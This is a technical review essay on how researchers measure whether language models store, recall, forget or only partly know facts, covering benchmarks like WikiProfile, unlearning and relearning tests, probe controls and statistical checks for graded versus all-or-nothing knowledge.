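A model that answers a question wrongly may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it for that question. *Inside-Out* looked for stored facts in hidden states, which outside researchers can't read in closed models such as GPT-5. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only the models' answers. They compared each model's success when given a passage in which it had probably read the fact during training with its success on questions without the passage.

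### Two tests of storage, four of knowledge

One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded this fact. In the first, the model must continue a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the club's name. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the club, because models trained to chat may continue the passage sensibly without naming it. The passage doesn't contain the answer in either task.

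The model answers four questions without seeing the passage, to test whether it knows the fact. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played its first gig, one in words close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask, in the same two styles, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The model attempts each task eight times at temperature 1, and Gemini-2.5-Pro grades the attempts. The grade for a task q is

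g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which ignores answers that are vague or only partly right. A model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions. The researchers asked the four questions both with and without thinking, which is text that a model writes before its final answer. They didn't allow thinking on the passage tasks, where a model might have used it to work out an answer it hadn't stored. The results give each fact one of five profiles.

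| Profile | Passes either passage task | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not considered |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

If the Oasis fact is an encoding failure, the model can neither complete the passage nor answer all four questions. In direct recall, it completes the passage and answers all the questions immediately. In recall with thinking, it answers them all only after writing something first, such as what it recalls about the band's early days. If it completes the passage but still misses a question after thinking, the fact is a recall failure. In the last profile, the model can't complete the passage, but it may guess correctly by reasoning that Oasis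 came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there.

"Recall failure" covers a wide range of cases. A model that names the Boardwalk in all 16 answers to the direct questions but fails one of the four wordings of the reverse question, even with thinking, gets the same profile as a model that fails all four.

### What the models stored and what they could recall

The researchers built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the facts, wrote the questions, and used web search to discard questions with several possible answers. The researchers then tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of them.

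| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

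Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models make most of their factual errors because they fail to recall facts they have encoded.

Larger Gemma models recalled a much greater share of the facts they had encoded, although recall lagged behind storage. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion-parameter version 24% and the 27-billion-parameter version 47%. The paper nevertheless concludes that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, because recall failures in the Gemma family rise from 13% of facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But only an encoded fact can count as a recall failure, and the larger models had encoded far more facts.

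Popularity had a similar effect. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. On this evidence, Gemini-3-Pro has stored most of the rare facts but has trouble recalling them. Earlier researchers usually took errors on rare facts as a sign that models had no room to store them.

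### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as having encoded a fact, but it has to pass four out of four to count as knowing it. This difference would produce a gap even if the passage gave no help at all. Suppose a model passes every task with the same probability p, and its success on one task has no bearing on the others. Then

share encoded = 1 − (1 − p)², share known = p⁴.

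| Chance of passing each task | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 84% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| Known | 13% | 24% | 41% | 66% |

At p = 0.8, the model would seem to have stored 96% of the facts but to know only 41%. At p = 0.92, it would seem to have stored 99% and to know 72%, which is close to Gemini-3-Pro's result.

The calculation overstates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. If it always passed either all the tasks or none, the rule would produce no gap. GPT-5's results suggest that it is far from that extreme. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in the two directions were independent, it would pass all four questions for 61%. The shares in the table of profiles imply that it actually passed all four for about 65%.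 The direct questions are a fairer test of whether GPT-5 can recall what it has stored, because they have the same answer as the passage tasks. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of encoded facts, about half the 35% for which it failed at least one of the four questions.

The popularity gap has the same weakness. Suppose a model passes each task 93% of the time for popular facts and 77% of the time for rare ones, again independently. It would have encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.7% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points, but it would know only 75% and 35%, a gap of 40. A single difference between popular and rare facts can therefore produce both a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall. The encoding scores are also too close to 100% to leave much room for a gap. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones, but it failed to recall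 encoded rare facts only 2.4 times as often as encoded popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds and found the same overall pattern. This doesn't answer the objection directly, because they kept the rule of one out of two and four out of four. But the strictest threshold, 0.99, rules out one version of it. In that version, a model has a 60% chance of answering any question about the Oasis fact correctly, with or without the passage. It would get at least five of eight answers right on 59% of tasks, so at a threshold of 0.5 the fact would count as encoded 84% of the time and as known 12% of the time. A fact that the model knows weakly but recalls equally well on every task would usually be mistaken for one that is stored but can't be recalled.

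At a threshold of 0.99, a model would need to get eight answers out of eight right on one of the passage tasks. If it succeeded 60% of the time, it would do this for about 3% of facts. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at that threshold, so they must produce most of the answers almost without fail in at least one passage. Most of the facts they can't recall are therefore weak in only some contexts.

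The researchers also tested whether wording mattered, and found no significant difference between the two styles of question in any of 104 comparisons. But these tests compare overall success rates, and two wordings could each succeed for 80% of facts while both succeed for only 64%. Comparing the direct question with the version that follows the passage would be a simpler check. The two questions have the same answer and nearly the same wording, so any difference in success would come from the passage.

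The passage might also help a model guess the answer. The researchers told Gemini-2.5-Pro to reject facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B succeeded on a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so most answers aren't obvious. A much larger model may still infer some of them. Testing the models on facts more recent than their training data would give an estimate of how often that happens.

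### Recognising an answer to a reverse question

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Every model in the WikiProfile study except Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. As models grew, failing only the reverse questions became the most common reason for not knowing a fact.

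The pattern changed when the researchers offered four possible answers. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, describe this as recognition without recall and argue that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, not missing knowledge. The scoring rule can't explain the change, because models had to pass both wordings in each direction and format.

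The result suggests that models have stored the facts, but they may have stored the link in only one direction. When a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk and lists "Oasis" as an option, a model can start from Oasis and recall the club, which is the direction it learned. Without the options, it can start only from the club.

Some wrong options may also be easy to rule out. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The right answer is Love and Money, but one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which a model could rule out from the word "former" in the question.

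### Why thinking can help with a simple question

Thinking can help a model recall a fact such as where Oasis first played, although the reason is less clear than it is for arithmetic. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

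Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking helps a model reach stored facts. How strongly the model knows each fact could explain the result equally well, because facts that pass a passage task are probably closer to the pass mark on the other questions too. Suppose a model answers a question about one fact correctly 45% of the time and a question about another 5% of the time. If thinking adds 15 points to both, only the first rises above the 50% pass mark. The comparison also rests on few unencoded facts in the strongest models, about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro.

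The researchers also considered whether thinking helps by making answers more varied, and their results suggest that this can't fully explain the benefit. Variety gives a model more chances to be right, so it could take the Oasis question from no correct answers in eight to two, but it couldn't make the model correct nearly every time. Yet thinking did increase the share of questions that models trained to think answered correctly almost every time. When the researchers only prompted three Gemma models to reason step by step, the models answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently. The benefit may depend on training, though the Gemma models differ from the others in many other ways.

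Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps models recall facts. They tested three models that can run with or without thinking on 2,000 factual questions. Thinking raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They found no sign that thinking helped more with questions that needed several steps, although their data included few of these.

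Thinking before answering may help a model recall a fact by giving it extra computation. Each token passes through the layers once, so a model that answers immediately has a fixed number of steps in which to find the fact. Each token it writes before answering adds another pass, and later tokens can use the results through attention. To isolate this effect in Gemini-2.5-Flash, the researchers replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct.

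| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| With the repeated sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| With normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The normal-thinking figures come from a later experiment in the paper. If it used the same questions, the meaningless text provided most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, so the gain doesn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, more repetition helped up to about 2,048 tokens, after which results got steadily worse. Repetition didn't fully match normal thinking at any length.

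The rest seems to come from the content of the thinking. When a model thinks about a factual question, it often writes down related facts, and these may make the answer easier to recall, as one memory prompts another in people. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the remaining ones to the model with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of about the same length.

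For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. When it was given the names of the first nine, it correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. When it was given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. This is not quite an example of simple recall, because a list of nine kings turns the question into one about who came next. The researchers also removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere among the facts, making the model more likely to give it.

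If related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones could mislead it. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause more errors in both the thinking and the answer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question and found a smaller difference.

These experiments show that the text before an answer can affect whether a model recalls a fact, even when that text contains no information. A model's success rate on a bare question is therefore a poor measure of how firmly it has stored the fact.

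### Recovering facts by training on other facts

A model can also stop recalling a fact. If it recalls the fact again after training that never mentions it, some trace must have remained. Researchers mostly use this test to evaluate unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous or private information from a model while leaving the rest intact.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a version in which the retraining can't teach the missing answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. The test had three steps:

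1. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts in a set.
2. They retrained the model on 628 of these facts.
3. They tested it on 157 others that the retraining had left out.

Someone who learns when one event took place can't work out the year of an unrelated one. If the model answers the 157 questions correctly, it must be using information that the unlearning had hidden but not removed. Deeb and Roger measured this with

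recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of retraining. They tried three unlearning methods. One pushes the model's predictions away from the facts, another disrupts its hidden states when it reads about them, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, which is the first and longest phase of training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

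Guessing raises that figure somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice with four options. If the original model scores 80%, a model that had lost all the information would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the information would still have survived.

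Deeb and Roger checked the method with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned these birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so retraining teaches almost nothing about the facts left out. They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and applied the three unlearning methods. Recovery was still high for the method that disrupts hidden states but below 35% for the other two, which is little better than guessing, so the test does not always recover facts after unlearning. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes that unlearning can easily reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

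To make sure the facts stayed in a language model, researchers trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it got 98% right, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the target birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. At 35%, the model had looked much like one that didn't know the target birthdays, although the layers that stored them hadn't changed.

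### When a fact doesn't come back

A fact that doesn't return after retraining may still be stored in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining might not recover facts if each is hidden in a different way or place. The result also depends on the training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested relearning with several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters. Low rates recovered nothing, and high rates ruined the model. Stochastic gradient descent, a common training algorithm, recovered nothing from any model at the settings used.

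Damage to the whole model can also look like successful removal of a fact. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised the accuracy of two unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by 27 and 30 points, but versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

Two models with similarly low accuracy on a set of facts can also retain different amounts of knowledge about them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test to compare unlearning methods at points where accuracy on the target facts was nearly identical before retraining. Adding a new component to one method consistently led to lower accuracy after retraining.

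*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences with the same form as the test questions restored forgotten information, even when the sentences were about different entities, while retraining on text about the right entities in a different form did not. This suggests that unlearning partly teaches a model not to answer questions of a certain form. The finding doesn't weaken the case that the facts remained in the model, because sentences about other entities couldn't have supplied a missing birth year.

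### Traces left after ordinary forgetting

Models also forget facts when nobody intends it, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, but a drop in accuracy alone can't show whether the facts are gone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets such forgetting as a loss of access, mainly because the model still assigned high probability to one statement of each fact. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that it didn't test whether the facts could be recovered.

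*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) provides that test. It describes a model that learned a set of facts and then trained only on new ones. Its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, then returned as it kept training on the same new facts. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the information must have survived the collapse.

Recall then declined again, more slowly. The paper attributes the initial collapse to a change that moves many old facts together and that later training can undo. It attributes the slow decline to lasting changes specific to each fact, which build up. When the new facts had different answers, recall of the old ones fell steadily and didn't recover. The same fall in accuracy can therefore occur because the model has temporarily lost access to facts or because it is gradually losing the facts themselves.

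Relearning could also measure how much of a forgotten fact remains in a model. The measure, called savings, is how much faster the model relearns the fact than a comparable model that never knew it learns it. Deeb and Roger had objected that the speed of relearning means little without a baseline. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), also from October, uses controls as the baseline for models that had learned the facts, and calculates savings for each fact.

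The models that had learned the facts still did slightly better than the controls before relearning began, and this advantage alone could have produced the savings. The researchers therefore estimated the savings for a fact without that advantage. The estimate was positive in every analysis, though it may involve extending the fitted line beyond the data. They claim only that savings remain after adjusting for the differences in behaviour they could measure. If the result holds up, a fact can leave a trace that makes relearning easier even when the model answers no better than one that never learned it.

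## Telling weak knowledge from no knowledge, and degrees from a mixture

Researchers have taken faster relearning, an intermediate probe score and a 60% success rate as evidence that a model partly knows something. Each result could also occur because the model lacks the fact, because it knows some of the tested facts fully and others not at all, or because of how the researchers measured it. There are standard checks for each of these alternative explanations, but few studies of factual knowledge apply all of them.

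### What a probe can learn on its own

A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy doesn't prove that hidden states contain the property it predicts. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

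A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

The same error can arise when a study asks several questions about each entity. Suppose a study asks five questions about each of 1,000 people, and the model answers nearly all the questions about some people and almost none about the others. If questions about one person appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise which group each person belongs to. It might score 88% on the real labels and 84% on random labels assigned one per person. Keeping all of a person's questions in the same set prevents this, and accuracy on the random labels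 falls to chance.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. Hidden states identify words, so labels attached to words can be partly read from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random-label tasks look nothing like language, since they require "love" to be always a noun or always a verb.

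Newer controls are designed to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could likewise shuffle "known" and "unknown" labels among people with the same profession and similar popularity. To beat a control probe trained on those labels, a probe would have to detect more than profession and popularity.

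### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

As Brzezinka's test with shuffled labels showed, choosing the best of many layers inflates an AUROC. With 40 independent layers and a 5% false-positive rate at each, at least one layer would appear to work by chance 87% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predicted whether four models would answer medical questions correctly, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC across all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would therefore be weak evidence, even though it is well above the chance level of 0.5.

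Researchers should repeat their other choices for each shuffle too. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), one test refitted the classifier and repeated the choice of its settings within each of 1,000 permutations. If b of the shuffled results are at least as good as the real one, the usual p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 1,000),

which is about 0.001 when b is zero.

If a correction stays fixed while the labels are shuffled, a permutation test ignores the uncertainty in that correction. Braun's preprint *Excess Separability* (2026) used probes to look for signs that benchmark questions had appeared in a model's training text. After Braun subtracted an estimated baseline for ordinary differences between the texts, one comparison gave p = 0.0075. Including the baseline's uncertainty raised p to 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in models whose developers had deliberately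 trained them on the test questions. Braun leaves open whether transformers have a familiarity direction at all. The study looked at whole benchmark questions, so it doesn't contradict the results on famous names.

### Baselines for spelling, popularity and guessing

Braun also requires that the two sets be indistinguishable to someone who sees only the text. Invented names usually fail this test. A better design compares three groups: entities the model has read about, real entities it hasn't, and invented ones. Suppose a probe's average scores for these groups are 2.0, 1.4 and −2.0. The gap between familiar and invented names is 4.0, but 3.4 of that is the gap between unfamiliar real names and invented ones, which has nothing to do with exposure. The second group could be people who became known only after the model's training data ended, if their names were otherwise similar.

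A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the spelling but no hidden states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses sequences of three to five characters as its classifier's input, much like the baseline that nearly matched the probes on Polish names. Popularity requires a separate baseline. If page views predict correct answers with an AUROC of 0.78 and a probe reaches 0.79, the two may contain the same information. But if a classifier that uses both reaches 0.86 on new entities, the probe adds information that page views lack.

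When a model is asked for the same fact repeatedly, its score should be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Zucchet and colleagues could calculate this rate exactly because they had invented the people in their data. If the rate is 20%, a model that doesn't know a fact has only a 1% chance of getting at least nine of 20 answers right. But in a benchmark of 1,000 facts the model doesn't know, about ten would reach that score by luck and look partly known.

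### Looking past the average

Once a signal has beaten these baselines, researchers still have to separate degrees from a mixture, and two answers per question already reveal something. For scores of right or wrong, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) gives the expected agreement between two independent runs as

agreement = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2V,

where p̄ is the average success rate and V is the variance of the rates across questions. In the earlier ten-fact example, both groups average 60%. Two runs agree on all ten facts if the model always knows six and never knows four, but on only 52% if every fact has a 60% success rate.

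On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the agreement was between 0.920 and 0.927 for three models. It would be 1 if the models either fully knew each fact or didn't know it at all, and never guessed correctly by luck. Some success rates must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the agreement figure doesn't show which ones. If the unstable scores each had a 50% chance of success, they would make up about 16% of the total. If each had a 10% chance, they would make up about 44%, and most of them could be lucky guesses.

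In tasks other than factual recall, models also often get the same question right on only some attempts. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that variation between repeated answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. But many of those tests involve mathematics or programming, where a model may make a mistake at any of several steps.

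Variation between items is also easy to mistake for evidence of two distinct groups. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions for each of 118 rules. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules was 0.222, about three times what sampling noise alone would produce, and the paper calls the distribution strongly bimodal (two-peaked). But only 18.8% of rules had accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, while 31.2% fell between 40% and 60%. These accuracies are averaged over the models, so individual models could still have two peaks. The excess variation shows that some rules were harder than others, but it could come from a smooth range of difficulty as well as from two distinct groups.

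### A switch and a gradient, measured with noise

Three invented populations of facts can show how many answers per fact it takes to tell all-or-nothing knowledge from knowledge by degrees. All three have an average success rate of 52.5%. In the first, the model knows half the facts and answers them correctly 95% of the time, and it guesses the other half with 10% success. The second is also all-or-nothing but noisier, with success rates of 77% and 28%. In the third, success rates are spread evenly from 10% to 95%. The table shows how many facts would have a middling score, meaning 40% to 65% of answers correct.

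| Answers per fact | Clean switch | Noisy switch | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 23% | 32% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 16% | 34% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 30% |

Ten answers per fact are enough to tell the clean switch from the graded population, since 100 facts would include about one middling score instead of the graded population's 32. The noisy switch is much harder to detect. With two answers per fact, its expected scores are exactly the same as the graded population's, because they depend only on the mean and variance of the success rates, and I chose rates that match on both.

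With 20 answers per fact, about 16 of 100 facts would get middling scores under the noisy switch and about 34 under the gradient, a large enough difference to tell the two apart. With 100 answers per fact, almost no facts would get middling scores under the noisy switch. The number of answers needed therefore depends on how reliably a model recalls the facts it has, which researchers rarely know in advance.

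### One component or two

Researchers can also fit statistical models to the counts and compare them. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes success rates with one or more Beta distributions, flexible curves over the range from 0 to 1. If component h has weight w_h and shape parameters α_h and β_h, the chance of y correct answers in m attempts is

P(y) = C(m, y) Σ_h w_h B(α_h + y, β_h + m − y) / B(α_h, β_h),

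where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y attempts out of m, and B is the Beta function. The fit chooses the weights and shapes that make the observed counts most probable. More components always fit at least as well, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters or a test on new data.

The number of components that fits best doesn't by itself show whether a model knows facts by degrees or all-or-nothing. A single Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.2 is U-shaped. With ten answers per fact, it puts 61% of facts at zero or ten correct, so it could fit quite well even if nearly every fact were either fully known or unknown. Conversely, two bell curves can fit better than one when the distribution is lopsided but has only one peak, as *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) warns in a study of animal ornaments.

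Hartigan's dip test checks for two peaks without assuming that the data follow a particular curve. As *Z-Dip* (2025) explains, it measures how far the data lie from the closest single-peaked distribution, then compares that distance with results from evenly spread random data. The test can miss a mixture when the groups overlap, because two equal bell curves merge into one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. If two equal groups of facts have success rates of 40% and 60%, researchers need about 25 answers per fact before two peaks appear.

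Scoring can also create peaks. *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?* (2024) found that scores on several question-answering tests, including TriviaQA, clustered at 0 and 1. A short answer usually matches the reference completely or not at all, so those peaks are weak evidence of how firmly a model knows the fact.

A test can also wrongly indicate two states when the data are graded. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined a neuroscience test of whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two states. When the test was transferred unchanged to a language model, its statistical models misclassified 989 of 12,000 simulated graded datasets as having two states. In the worst setting, they misclassified 651 of 1,000.

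The errors arose because the graded model gave every item the same threshold. Suppose the chance of recalling a fact is σ(k − t), where k is the number of clues and t is the fact's threshold. With five clues, facts with thresholds of 1, 2, 8 and 9 have success rates of 98%, 95%, 5% and 2%. They look like two known facts and two unknown ones, even though each fact's success rate rises gradually as clues are added. An adapted version of the test made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 two-state datasets, but those datasets were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were also too narrow in half of the graded settings.

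### Why a middle score may come from the probe

A probe trained on yes/no labels can give intermediate scores even if the model's knowledge doesn't come in degrees. Suppose every fact is either known or absent, and hidden states contain a noisy signal that averages 1 for known facts and −1 for absent ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.92, but it still gives a third of the facts scores between 0.2 and 0.8 because their signals are ambiguous. A score of 0.6 then means there is a 60% chance that the model knows the fact, not that it knows 60% of the fact or holds it at 60% strength.

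Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, built a detector of missing knowledge that illustrates the problem. It uses gradients, which describe how each parameter would have to change to reduce some error. The method has four steps:

1. Run the question through the model and compute an error. One version uses the uncertainty about the next token before the model answers, and the other uses the improbability of the answer the model gives.
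2. Compute the gradient for one set of weights in each layer. This gradient always lies within the space spanned by the layer's hidden states.
3. Estimate how many dimensions the gradient and the hidden states each effectively occupy, and divide the first number by the second.
4. Give the ratios from all layers to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.

The number of dimensions in step 3 is a stable rank. The version used before answering divides the sum of the singular values, which measure the spread in each direction, by the largest one. Singular values of 10, 5 and 5 give a rank of 2, while 10, 0.5 and 0.5 give 1.1. The idea is that questions the model can't answer require a different pattern of changes from questions it can. Dividing by the rank of the hidden states also makes the measure less sensitive to the length of the question.

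The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, with a probe on hidden states for comparison.

| Test | GRADE, before answering | GRADE, after answering | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.888 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.774 | 0.855 |
| HotpotQA | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| MMLU | 0.751 | 0.778 | 0.506 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| MATH | 0.841 | 0.962 | 0.607 |

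GRADE is a good detector by this standard, though the hidden-state probe had higher accuracy on MMLU for all three models tested. Neither version of GRADE uses the correct answer, so the gradient can't point towards the missing fact. The neural network has to learn from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany correct answers.

To label factual questions, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each one. They called a question answerable if at least 80% of the answers were correct and unanswerable if at most 20% were, and discarded the rest, which made up between 7.6% and 23.1% of questions depending on the dataset. A GRADE score of 0.5 could therefore mean that a question falls between the two groups, that it resembles neither, or that the detector failed to classify it.

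Another test used 500 questions that the model repeatedly answered with the same wrong answer. GRADE correctly marked 72.6% as unanswerable, compared with 67.5% for the hidden-state probe. A detector that called every question unanswerable would have scored 100%, so interpreting these scores requires results on a matching set of questions that the model answers confidently and correctly.

Researchers can instead train probes on graded labels, as Gottesman and Geva did with KEEN. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) does this for a different property, using both numerical scores and ordered tiers, and checks each against shuffled labels. Graded labels don't fully remove the ambiguity, because a probe that minimises squared error predicts the average for items it can't distinguish. It will return 0.6 for a group in which half the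 true values are 0.2 and half are 1.0. Plotting the true values for items with similar predictions would reveal the two clusters.

### Holding out the middle

Discarded questions could provide a much better test of degrees than the ones researchers keep:

1. Sample many answers to each question and select facts the model nearly always recalls and facts it recalls no more often than by guessing.
2. Train a probe on these two groups only, with similar relations, popularity and name lengths in each.
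3. Apply it to facts with intermediate success rates and record its raw scores, before the logistic function.
4. Check whether the scores rise with the success rates, and whether facts with the same rate form one cluster or two.
5. Test whether the scores predict something the researchers haven't yet used, such as success with a different wording or the speed of relearning.

The fourth step needs the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the extremes have average raw scores of −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. If models hold facts by degrees, facts with a 50% success rate might score around 0 with the same spread. If these facts are a mixture of known facts that the prompts bring out poorly and absent facts that are easy to guess, half would score around −3 and half around 3. The average would still be 0, but the standard deviation would be about 3.2.

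The fifth step guards against a probe detecting some other property that changes with success rate, such as answer length. The probe's score should predict the new behaviour among facts with the same original success rate, popularity and relation. Even a probe that passes may detect information that the model doesn't use.

### Steering, patching and mediation

To find out whether a model uses degrees of confidence, researchers have to change its internal confidence signal and see how it responds. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates high from low confidence, at four strengths each way. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and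 on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the hidden state's length, which makes it less likely that the effect came from disrupting the model.

This shows that the direction affects abstention. As in Brzezinka's steering experiment, though, each question could switch abruptly at its own steering strength. The direction also came from comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent a preference for abstaining.

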